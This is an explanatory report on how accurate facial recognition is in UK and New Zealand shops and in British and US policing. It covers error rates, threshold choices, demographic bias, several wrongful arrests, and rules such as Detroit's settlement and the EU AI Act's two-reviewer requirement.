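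Sainsbury's suspended Facewatch at Arnold's store but blamed human error and repeated that the system is 99.98 percent accurate. That figure means little unless we know what it counts. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) reports that Facewatch sent more than 50,000 alerts in April 2026. If 99.98 percent of them were right, about 10 were wrong. But if the figure is the share of innocent visitors who do not set off an alert, a supermarket with 5,000 visitors a day would have about one false alert daily. According to SmarterArticles, no independent auditor has checked the figure, and Facewatch itself judges which matches are right. Under either meaning, mistakes like those made with Long and Rajah would not lower the figure.

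Clearing one's name can also be difficult. When Clayton called the number on a Facewatch poster, he reached a recording telling him to send an email. He learned what he was accused of only after formally requesting his data. The Rite Aid order would normally require a store to explain the accusation when it added a customer to the gallery. Britain's regulator told Facewatch in 2022 that it had broken data protection law in eight respects but took no enforcement action, according to SmarterArticles.

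### A supermarket trial with published error figures

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, tested face recognition in 25 stores from February to September 2024. The cameras scanned almost 226 million faces and produced 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches, according to 1News' *Foodstuffs successfully trials facial recognition* (2025). The other 534 were either false or never confirmed.

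Staff approached about 875 people after a match and got the wrong person five times, according to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*. A later count, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, found nine wrong approaches, and in two of them staff asked the shopper to leave. The next table combines these figures and assumes the number of approaches did not change between the two counts.

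| What the errors are compared with | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 534 unconfirmed alerts | About 1 in 423,000 |
| Alerts | 534 unconfirmed alerts | 31% |
| People whom staff approached | 5 to 9 wrong people | 1 in 175 to 1 in 97 |

A supplier could use the top row to advertise an accuracy above 99.999 percent. The bottom row is closer to field reliability, because it measures how often staff confronted the wrong person. It also suggests that human review worked well. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false, the number of false alerts that staff acted on was less than 2 percent of that total. Volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues accepted at least 8.5 percent of false matches. But some unconfirmed alerts may have been right, and the count of wrong approaches may omit customers who left without complaining.

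New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner concluded that the trial complied with the country's Privacy Act but called for improvements before any permanent or wider use.

### Less time to catch a mistake

Sainsbury's is expanding Facewatch from 55 stores to about 200 by the end of 2026. It reports that 90 percent of the people the system identifies do not return, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). If that is accurate, the system may well deter thieves. But the 90 percent figure is not an error rate, and it could count an innocent customer who stayed away after a false accusation as a success.

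Facewatch also plans to alert the police about four seconds after a match, according to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026). SmarterArticles notes that the plan covers only the most serious entries in the gallery. Any human review within those four seconds would be very brief, and Hua and colleagues found that people rely on the system more under time pressure.

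Tesco, another British supermarket chain, will use facial recognition in over 3,000 stores to search recorded images after an incident, according to *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the plan. Searching afterward is slower, but it gives staff time to check receipts, video and the original incident report before they confront anyone.

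## Two British police systems, one for live crowds and one for stored images

British police search for faces both live and after the event. In London, officers wait beside cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. Forces across the country also search about 19 million stored mugshots for people caught on video. The London cameras now produce very few false alerts, and police report no arrests from those alerts. But a mugshot search led to a man's arrest for a burglary in a place he had never visited, even though such searches leave more time for checks.

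### The first London trials

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019 (Wilding, 2026, *The rise of facial recognition policing*). Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of them. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) assessed 42 matches. Staff dismissed 16 of these on screen, and four people disappeared into the crowd before officers reached them. Officers stopped the other 22 people and found that eight of the matches were correct and 14 were wrong.

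Officers therefore confirmed only 19 percent of the matches. Staff had removed many doubtful ones, but nearly two-thirds of the stops were still mistakes.

### A recent year of alerts

Live cameras led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). They scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. If each arrest followed a separate right alert, then

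share of alerts that were right ≥ 962 / (962 + 10) = 99.0%

This figure is a minimum, because a correct alert does not always lead to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. If fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest, there were more than 1,900 alerts, and at least 99.4 percent of them were correct.

The figures for calendar year 2025 are similar. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 1,010 arrests from more than 3.5 million faces. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts for what appears to be the same year, so at least 98.8 percent of alerts were correct.

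The base rate explains part of this success. About 1 face in 3,100 led to an arrest, while only about 1 in 300,000 set off a false alert. With the same false alert rate, a much larger share of alerts would be wrong in a place with few wanted people. A trial by rail police in London came close to showing this. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests. If there were also no correct alerts, every alert was wrong, even though the false alert rate was lower than the Met's.

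Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, also produced one false alert while scanning 470,000 faces, but police there did make arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Met chose Croydon partly for its high crime rate. One false alert is too few to compare the two systems' accuracy, but the difference in arrests shows how much an alert system's usefulness depends on where police put the cameras.

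### What changed after the trials

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2023) tested face recognition for the Met and South Wales Police, and Wilding reports that NPL found "a substantial improvement" in accuracy. The Met now uses a threshold of at least 0.6, and typically 0.64, on the scale of its software from the Japanese company NEC.

The watchlist also affects how many alerts are correct. A shorter list produces fewer false matches, and a list with more people who are likely to walk past produces more correct alerts. Adding people whom officers only want to check on could therefore raise the share of correct alerts without leading to any more arrests. The Met's annual totals do not show how much of the improvement came from the watchlist, the threshold or the algorithm.

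Officers also spoke to people during the early trials, so those conversations cannot explain why the alerts became more accurate, but they help explain why false alerts rarely lead to arrests. In the year with ten false alerts, officers did not stop four of the people flagged. If they stopped the other six, comparing faces prevented only four of the ten possible mistaken stops, and officers needed a conversation or an identity check to clear the rest. Ten cases are too few to measure how well officers compare faces, but they suggest that reviewing the two pictures would not have been enough to clear everyone.

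### Disputes over the false alerts

The Met reports a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent of faces scanned. As in the New Zealand supermarket trial, dividing errors by faces scanned makes the rate look tiny. But even as a share of all the Met's alerts, false alerts were no more than about 1 percent. Neither figure measures how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, which is a more serious limitation.

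Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the faces scanned belonged to Black people. If the share was half and the software had the same false alert rate for every group, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5 percent of the time. If the share was 30 percent, that would happen about one time in 600.

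Even a significant imbalance would not prove that the software was at fault, because the makeup of the watchlist also matters. The Met says it sends cameras to crime hotspots, which could affect who passes them. But the sample is also too small to show that the system is fair. Fussey made a similar objection when the Met cited NPL's 2023 test as evidence that its technology was free of bias.

The software issued a false alert for Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge station in February 2024. It had matched him to his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. According to Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give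 fingerprints. A stricter threshold may not prevent a match between close relatives, but officers who already doubted the match had less reason to press him for proof.

The Met later agreed to pay Thompson to settle his original claim. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, continued to challenge the force's revised policy of September 2024, arguing that it left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras. The High Court rejected the challenge in April 2026.

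Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, said the judgment confirmed that the force used the technology "responsibly and with care", but the judges wrote that they were not concerned with the merits of live face recognition. Thompson and Carlo had accepted that the police could lawfully use it and had not argued that its use was disproportionate, so the court did not need to decide whether the false alert rate was acceptable. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also notes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. On race, the judges found that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of discrimination, according to the BBC report *Court challenge over Met Police's use of live facial recognition lost*.

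### How police search 19 million mugshots

The Police National Database has offered face searches since 2014. According to Wilding, police made 3,360 searches that year, nearly 20,000 in 2021 and 85,000 in 2022, after a software upgrade. They now make more than 25,000 a month.

The gallery consists of photographs police took of people they had arrested. It includes people who were never charged, because forces have kept most of these pictures indefinitely. One mistaken arrest can therefore make an innocent person a candidate in every later search.

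The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software the database uses, which comes from the German company Cognitec. NPL used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, film extras and police cadets. It built a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real mugshots, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

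With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The pictures, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, were much better than typical surveillance images. The next table shows the results when NPL applied a threshold. The last four columns give the false positive identification rate.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positives, everyone | Black women | Asian men | White men |
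|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 15.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 38.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.70 instead of 0.80, the system found less than 1 percent more of the people in the gallery, but false positives were 12 times as common. They were also much more common for some groups than for others. At 0.70, a search for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned a false match seven times out of ten.

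Hit rates also differed by ethnic group at the strictest threshold, 0.90, where they were 98 percent for Asian people, 91 percent for white people and 87 percent for Black people. These figures show differences in how often the system missed a correct match, not in how often it returned a false one.

NPL points out that a false match harms someone in the gallery rather than the person in the probe image, and that the two usually belong to the same demographic group. NPL therefore estimated who would appear as the top candidate if police searched for people who weren't in the gallery, in the same demographic proportions as arrests. Asian men made up about 7 percent of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 27 percent of the wrong top candidates. Part of this gap arises because the test gallery contained as many Asian men as white men, which the real database probably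 doesn't.

### From 180,000 photographs to 19 million

The real gallery is more than 100 times as large as the one NPL used. If the software compares the probe with each photograph separately, the formula that links the false match rate to gallery size gives a rough estimate of the effect of this difference. Suppose police make 1,000 searches, and the gallery includes the culprit in half of them.

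| Threshold | Searches that return the culprit | False positives in the other 500, with 180,000 photos | With 19 million photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 460 | 0 | 0 to about 40 |
| 0.85 | 487 | 1 | about 95 |
| 0.80 | 495 | about 14 | about 470 |

The top row has a range because finding no false positives in 3,914 searches does not prove that the true rate is zero. In the bottom row, among searches that return a result, the share whose results include the culprit falls from about 97 percent to about 51 percent when the gallery grows.

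These estimates for the full database are probably too high, because the database is likely to contain proportionally more white men, whom this software rarely confuses, and because poor probe images would score lower against everyone. But the estimates show why a threshold that seems safe in a gallery of 180,000 may not be safe in one of 19 million.

The software is also old. Cognitec released this version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

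### Why police reversed a stricter threshold

Police chiefs learned from an NPL review in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, that the software was more likely to return wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, ordered a higher threshold. Most of this account comes from documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey and reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

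Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed its decision the following month. At today's rate of 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would leave officers without a lead in about 10,500 more of them.

However, the lost leads may have had little value. In NPL's test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed only about 8 percent of the correct matches. In police use, the higher threshold cut the number of searches that returned results by three-quarters. Either many of those results had contained only innocent people, or the probe images were so poor that correct matches also scored low. These two figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The council could have found out by reviewing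 old searches in which other evidence later identified the culprit, and counting how many of those culprits the higher threshold would have missed.

Police forces argued that the bias posed little risk because a person would decide whether to make an arrest. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, also says that trained officers review results before anyone acts on them. But the more look-alikes a list contains, the more chances the reviewer has to choose the wrong person. According to Wilding, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had arrested after he appeared 32nd on a candidate list. Somebody must have chosen him over 31 faces that the software had ranked as more similar to the suspect's.

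After NPL's results became public in December 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, concluded that police had deployed the tool "without adequate safeguards".

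The Home Office and the police chiefs' council have refused to say what threshold the database now uses, so outsiders cannot tell which row of NPL's results is closest to ordinary police work.

### Alvi Choudhury's arrest

In January 2026, two police officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away.

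Thames Valley Police had searched the database with a surveillance video image of the burglar, and the search returned a mugshot of Choudhury from 2021. Police in Portsmouth had arrested him that year after a fight in which he says he was the victim, then released him without charge. He did not know that police still had his picture, according to White's BBC report, *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*.

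Before the arrest, the investigating officers compared the mugshot with the video and decided that the two men matched. Choudhury would have been about 21 in the mugshot, but he had a full beard by the time of his arrest. He thought the burglar, who had no facial hair, looked about 18. He also noticed differences in the nose, lips, eyes and skin tone. The old photograph may have contributed to the officers' mistake by making Choudhury look closer to the burglar's age.

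Choudhury told the arresting officers that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary and offered evidence. They were local Hampshire officers acting for Thames Valley, so they took him to a cell to wait for investigators to question him. He remembers officers at the station laughing when he asked whether the burglar looked anything like him. In Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, he also says that the officers who came to interview him already knew he was the wrong man because they had compared the video with his picture. If that picture was the mugshot, they had reached the opposite conclusion from the same two images. Police released him at about 2 a.m., after nearly ten hours.

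Thames Valley Police apologized for the distress but denied the arrest was unlawful. The force said face recognition had provided intelligence but "did not determine the arrest", because the officers had relied on their own visual assessment. It had also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

Both statements could be true. The software could have selected the wrong man because it confuses Asian faces more often, and the officers could then have accepted the match. As in Detroit, a second opinion that the faces looked alike added little to a match based on resemblance. A single case cannot show whether bias in the software caused the error. Nobody has published Choudhury's similarity score or the threshold, so it is unclear whether the stricter setting would have kept him off the list.

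*How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by Choudhury's lawyer, Gould, lists warning signs that police seem to have ignored: the distance, the age of the photograph and his lack of convictions. The distance was a reason to look for evidence of travel, though a burglar can drive 100 miles. The lack of convictions was weaker evidence, since a burglar may never have been convicted before. His work meetings would have been the best test, and police could have asked about them before sending officers to his door.

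Choudhury is seeking damages for false imprisonment, among other claims. He worries that the new mugshot police took of him in January could lead to another false match. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches as of November 2025. That is weak evidence that there were none, because Choudhury learned about the face search only after he complained, and others may never find out how police got their names.

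### Why the pressure on the threshold differs

With live cameras, a loose threshold creates more work for the police themselves. If the cameras flagged 2.7 percent of innocent passers-by, as the database software did at a threshold of 0.80 in NPL's test, scanning three million faces a year would produce about 81,000 false alerts. Officers could not speak to that many people, and they would soon stop trusting the alerts.

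In a database search, a threshold that is too high is easier to notice than one that is too low. A detective who gets an empty list knows at once that the search has failed, while a wrong candidate looks like progress. The higher base rate also makes a low threshold seem reasonable, since a burglar is much more likely to be among 19 million mugshots than a random pedestrian is to be on a watchlist.

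The two systems also differ in when police check a match. An officer beside a live camera can ask for a name and look at an identity card before deciding on an arrest. That can still be intrusive, as Thompson found, but it usually reveals a mistake on the spot. A detective with a mugshot has more time but no one to question, and in Choudhury's case the first real check came after hours in a cell. The data protection regulator audited five forces and found that they complied better with its rules in live use than in searches of stored images, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

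The Home Office plans to replace the database's software with an algorithm that it says showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests. More accurate software should let forces raise the threshold while losing fewer correct matches. Forces could instead keep the threshold low to get more leads, but investigators would then get longer lists and would again have to notice for themselves that a suspect had been at work in another city.

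## Rules that require confirmation before an arrest

The police departments that arrested Porcha Woodruff and Robert Dillon both told officers to treat a face match as only a lead. Some newer rules also require other evidence before a lineup or an arrest. These rules give less protection when that evidence could also point to an innocent person who looks like the culprit.

### Why the "lead only" instruction fails

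According to the ACLU, the International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a match "a strong clue, and nothing more," which officers must corroborate with other facts. Detroit's 2019 policy called for "further investigation." Neither specifies which facts would be enough. An officer who shows a witness a photo lineup has investigated further and may honestly believe this satisfies the policy.

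Police in Louisiana got a warrant for Randal Quran Reid based only on a match from Clearview AI, although their agency had signed a contract acknowledging that officers must do "further research" to verify such results. Reid lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana, but he spent nearly a week in jail. In New Jersey, an officer who had seen a shoplifting suspect looked at the software's match, Nijeer Parks, and said the face fit his memory. His check only repeated the software's test of whether Parks looked like the suspect.

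According to the ACLU of Maryland, police had received a warning of this kind in most of the known wrongful arrests. Warnings are therefore not enough, but they may still prevent some wrongful arrests. The public rarely hears about cases in which an officer heeds a warning and drops a bad lead.

Other rules set specific requirements for the software instead of the evidence. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires algorithms that NIST has evaluated and a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but leaves the percentage for each department to fill in. That minimum does not help a detective decide whether the person on the screen was at the crime scene, whatever percentage the department chooses.

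### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The city agreed to pay him $300,000 (Insurance Journal, *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting*, 2024) and to adopt new police rules, which are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The court can enforce the settlement for four years, during which the city may not weaken the protections.

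Detroit officers may no longer arrest someone or request a warrant based on a face match without "additional independent reliable evidence," even if a witness also picks that person from a lineup. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must also confirm that reliable evidence other than the match indicates that the suspect committed the crime.

Several other terms address specific failures in the Williams case.

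| What happened to Williams | Detroit's rule now |
|---|---|
| Police ran a face search over stolen watches | Searches only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion |
| The lineup witness had only watched the video | Witnesses must have seen the suspect in person |
| A detective told her about the face match | Officers may not mention face recognition to a witness |
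| The detective who knew which photo was his stayed in the room | The officer showing the photos must not know who the suspect is |
| The search image was dark and partly hidden by a cap | The search report must list such defects and accompany any warrant request |
| The search missed his current license photo | The report must state how many other photos of the suspect the gallery holds, and their dates |

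The last rule would alert a reader that other photos exist, but it does not require the report to state whether the search returned them.

Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each lead, and two commanders must give written approval for any resulting arrest or warrant request. Breaking the face recognition rules counts as major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal.

The rules give phone data, eyewitness testimony, a timeline and DNA as examples of other evidence. Eyewitness testimony may still depend on resemblance, unless the witness remembers something else, such as a license plate.

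Detroit also bars officers from putting an image from the face search into the lineup. That rule would not have helped Woodruff, because the detective in her case had already used a different photo of her, which still showed a look-alike. The requirement for other evidence before the lineup would have protected her much better.

### Indiana's limit on lineups

A similar Indiana law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). Police who use face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless "other evidence" supports a belief that the suspect committed the crime, under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026). Psychologists' guidelines cited by Argueta and colleagues recommend evidence-based grounds for suspicion before any lineup, whether or not police used software.

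Argueta and colleagues suggest that such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. It would have applied to Dillon's case, because the detective had only the match when he showed the restaurant manager a lineup. But the law restricts lineups and not arrests, so it would have made no difference in an Indiana case described by the ACLU. A detective there got a warrant by stating that Clearview's software had been used "to positively identify the female suspect," with no further check.

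The law also does not require the other evidence to be based on something besides the suspect's appearance, so a detective might try to count their own comparison of the suspect's photo with the surveillance video as that evidence.

If police break the lineup rules in the Indiana Code (2026), a defendant can use the violation in court to support a claim that the witness picked the wrong person. That may help at trial, but prosecutors dropped the charges against Williams, Woodruff and Dillon before trial. The law also allows an alternative lineup procedure, approved by the state's police training board, when the normal one is impossible or impracticable.

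Requiring police to find other evidence before a lineup may leave some crimes unsolved. If a stranger robs someone on an empty street, the victim's memory may be the only evidence apart from the video, and that memory may fade while police look for more.

### Two reviewers under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires more reviewers rather than a different kind of evidence. Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification from a remote biometric system, such as one that searches for a face from surveillance video, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not cover systems that only check a claimed identity, such as passport gates.

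EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are the areas where a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty. The Act originally scheduled the rule to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2, 2027.

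The two reviewers can satisfy Article 14 by looking at the same two faces. How much the second one helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted 21 percent of the most convincing false matches. If two reviewers' errors were unrelated, then

share that both reviewers accept = 0.21 × 0.21 = 4.4%

But suppose that everyone accepts the same 21 of every 100 false matches because they look so convincing, and rejects the other 79. Two reviewers would then accept 21 percent, the same as one. The real figure probably lies in between, because the experiment found that some pairs were harder than others for people in general. Requiring two people to agree also means rejecting more true matches. The volunteers recognized 67 percent of the true pairs, so two people might both accept as few as 45 percent.

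Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that they created a policy requiring three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest. Woodruff was arrested in 2023, and if staff followed the policy in her case, three people approved a lead to the wrong woman.

The next table gives estimates of how each rule would have affected four of the earlier cases, based on publicly known evidence and assuming that officers followed the rule.

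| Case | Detroit's rules | Indiana's law | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | No search, lineup or arrest | No lineup | Probably no effect, since an examiner and a supervisor had already agreed |
| Porcha Woodruff | No lineup or arrest | No lineup | Probably no effect |
| Robert Dillon | No lineup or arrest | No lineup | Uncertain |
| Angela Lipps | No search or arrest | No effect, since there was no known lineup | Uncertain |

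Two careful reviewers could not have protected Lipps if the fake ID really carried her picture, because the match itself would have been right.

### Woodruff and Osorio in court

Police can also face lawsuits when they arrest someone without probable cause. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's suit against the officer who prepared the warrant. Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause, according to Insurance Journal. The officer did not immediately know of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

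Levy wrote that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable," and the ACLU, ACLU of Ohio, NACDL and Innocence Project quoted that passage in their *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) in a separate Ohio case. But Woodruff's arrest also rested on the victim's choice from the lineup.

Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit has gone further. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) recounts the lawsuit's claim that Detective Ryan Kilmer searched for the man's face and the software returned an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile. At least one of the two results must have been wrong. Police arrested Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank.

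On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

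Kilmer denies wrongdoing and had claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith rejected that defense for now but has not ruled on whether Osorio's account is true. Florence's police policy already treated face matches only as leads.

The two rulings do not necessarily conflict. Osorio says Kilmer had only the match, while the officer in Woodruff's case also had a lineup choice. Meredith's ruling therefore offers little protection to someone in Woodruff's position if other judges accept a lineup as corroboration. In the Notre Dame experiment, a witness's choice raised the chance of guilt from 20 percent to only 40 percent when the look-alike came from the largest gallery. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof of guilt. If a court accepted 40 percent as enough, arrests on such evidence would be lawful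 even though six out of ten people arrested would be innocent.

### What police must tell the judge

A murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, concerns what police must disclose when they ask for a warrant. In February 2024, street cameras filmed a man shooting another man and then heading back toward an apartment building. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw someone near the building whose build, hairstyle, clothing and walk resembled the shooter's. They sent pictures of him from a store's video to an intelligence center, which searched for his face with Clearview AI and reported a "likely match" to Qeyeon Tolbert. Detectives believed Tolbert was on parole at an apartment in the building.

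The warrant application stated that police had received "an identification" through the center. It did not mention face recognition or, according to the groups' brief, that the search had returned at least eight candidate photos. Officers searched the apartment, found a gun and clothing, and arrested Tolbert. Prosecutors charged him with murder.

The trial judge threw out the evidence in January 2025, comparing the match to a tip from an anonymous informant. Three judges of the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *State v. Tolbert* (2025) because the trial judge had left essential questions unanswered, including whether the detective had misled the judge who signed the warrant, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and whether the application would still have justified a search with any false statements removed. The appeals court did not decide whether a face match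 is reliable evidence.

The trial court later suppressed the evidence again, and the state appealed a second time. That appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026).

The disclaimer on the search report may have made disclosure less likely. It told investigators to verify the identification independently, but it also barred them from using the results in "any court filing." An officer who took that literally might leave the match out of a warrant application, even though the judge would need to know about it. Detroit avoids this problem by requiring the search report to accompany the application.

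Unlike in the earlier cases, nobody has shown that the match to Tolbert was wrong. His address could be independent evidence, because few look-alikes would happen to live in the building the gunman seemed to have run to. But Tolbert's lawyers argued that a state record did not list the apartment as his parole address, and that the video showed the gunman entering a different building. The face match connected Tolbert only to the man in the store. Detectives linked that man to the shooting by where he was seen and by his build, hairstyle, clothing and walk.

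### Whether to ban police face searches

By April 2024, more than 20 US jurisdictions, including Boston, Pittsburgh and San Francisco, had barred police from using face recognition. The ACLU supports such bans because police have repeatedly failed to follow matches with adequate independent investigation. It knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States at that time; two years later, it knew of at least 14. Williams welcomed the safeguards in his settlement but said he would prefer police to "not use it at all."

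Secrecy strengthens the case for a ban. The groups' brief cites a *Washington Post* investigation that reviewed records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in 15 states and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. A defendant who does not know about a search cannot ask a court to enforce a confirmation rule. A city's ban would also need to cover requests to other agencies, since Fargo's police got Lipps's name from West Fargo.

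Police chiefs around Cleveland defend the tool as a way to cut weeks or months of work to minutes, according to Hoodline. Middleburg Heights, a suburb of about 15,000 people, recorded 1,377 searches in 2025. That count shows officers find the tool convenient, but it doesn't measure how many crimes the tool helped them solve. One shoplifting search there produced 284 leads, of which at most a few could have been right.

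In a law journal article, Perritt also opposes blanket restrictions. He argues that face recognition can be exceptionally useful and that existing criminal procedure can deal with mistakes through probable cause tests, pretrial release, grand juries and preliminary hearings. These safeguards work less well when the judge does not know where the suspect's name came from. Most also begin after the arrest, and pretrial release can depend on a bond that the suspect cannot afford, as happened to Lipps.

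Neither side has the figures to settle the dispute. The 14 wrongful arrests are only the known cases, and calculating an error rate would also require the total number of arrests that followed face searches. A success rate can't be calculated from a count of searches alone, because it depends on how many led to the right person in investigations that would otherwise have failed.

Detroit's rule limiting searches to serious crimes is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the tool for cases where leaving a crime unsolved does the most harm. The rule would have prevented the searches that led to the arrests of Williams, Lipps and Osorio. But a false match in a murder case can keep an innocent person in jail for much longer than one in a shoplifting case, so the searches that the rule still allows need the strictest confirmation.

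### Evidence that confirmation rules reduce errors

The evidence that these rules prevent wrongful arrests is indirect and comes mainly from cases in which police arrested the wrong person without independent evidence. Those cases show which arrests a rule could have prevented if officers had followed it, but not how often officers will follow it or how many guilty people will escape arrest because of it.

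An audit required by Detroit's settlement could provide better evidence. The police had 180 days to audit the arrests and warrants that followed face search leads between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to record whether independent evidence supported each arrest or warrant and notify prosecutors of any that lacked it. The results would show how common unsupported arrests were before the new rules, but not how many of the people arrested were innocent.

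Detroit also restricts which crimes justify a search, so a later fall in wrongful arrests would not by itself prove that the confirmation rule worked. The city's new forms allow a more direct test because they have boxes for the evidence behind each proposed arrest and for whether commanders approved it. If commanders never deny a request, either detectives have learned to bring good evidence or the approval has become a formality. Reading a sample of the files would show which explanation is right.

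## How to evaluate the whole decision

To measure how often police or shop staff act against the wrong person, evaluators have to follow each search to the resulting arrest, stop or shop ban, then find out whether it involved the right person. Detroit's audit will not measure how often such mistakes happen. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University's law school says that face recognition software performs almost perfectly in laboratories but has had no independent testing as police typically use it, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*.

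### What the testing standards leave out

The main international standards for biometric testing, the ISO/IEC 19795 series, focus on the algorithm's accuracy. Edakoth and colleagues note that one part deals with the staff who attend a biometric device, but that the series does not cover people who review matches. Guidelines from FISWG, a working group on comparing faces, do define the reviewer's job, but they set out procedures and treat the review as separate from the algorithm.

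An agency can therefore buy well-tested software, follow the guidelines on review, and still not know how often the software and reviewers together pick the wrong person. Comparing how well people catch each product's errors, as Edakoth and colleagues suggest, would help, but it would not test the lineup or the alibi check.

### How to run the evaluation

Evaluators should start with probe images from real cases, with the blur, cropping and editing they had when detectives submitted them. They need cases in which DNA, an arrest at the scene or something else other than the face identified the culprit. Solved cases are not a random sample, because culprits with an arrest record may be easier to catch and are more likely to be in the gallery.

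The test should also include searches for people who are not in the database. Evaluators can create these by hiding every photo of the culprit and repeating the search, so that any candidate a reviewer picks is innocent. They can then measure error rates separately for searches with and without the culprit in the database, and weight the two rates by their best estimate of how often each situation occurs in real searches.

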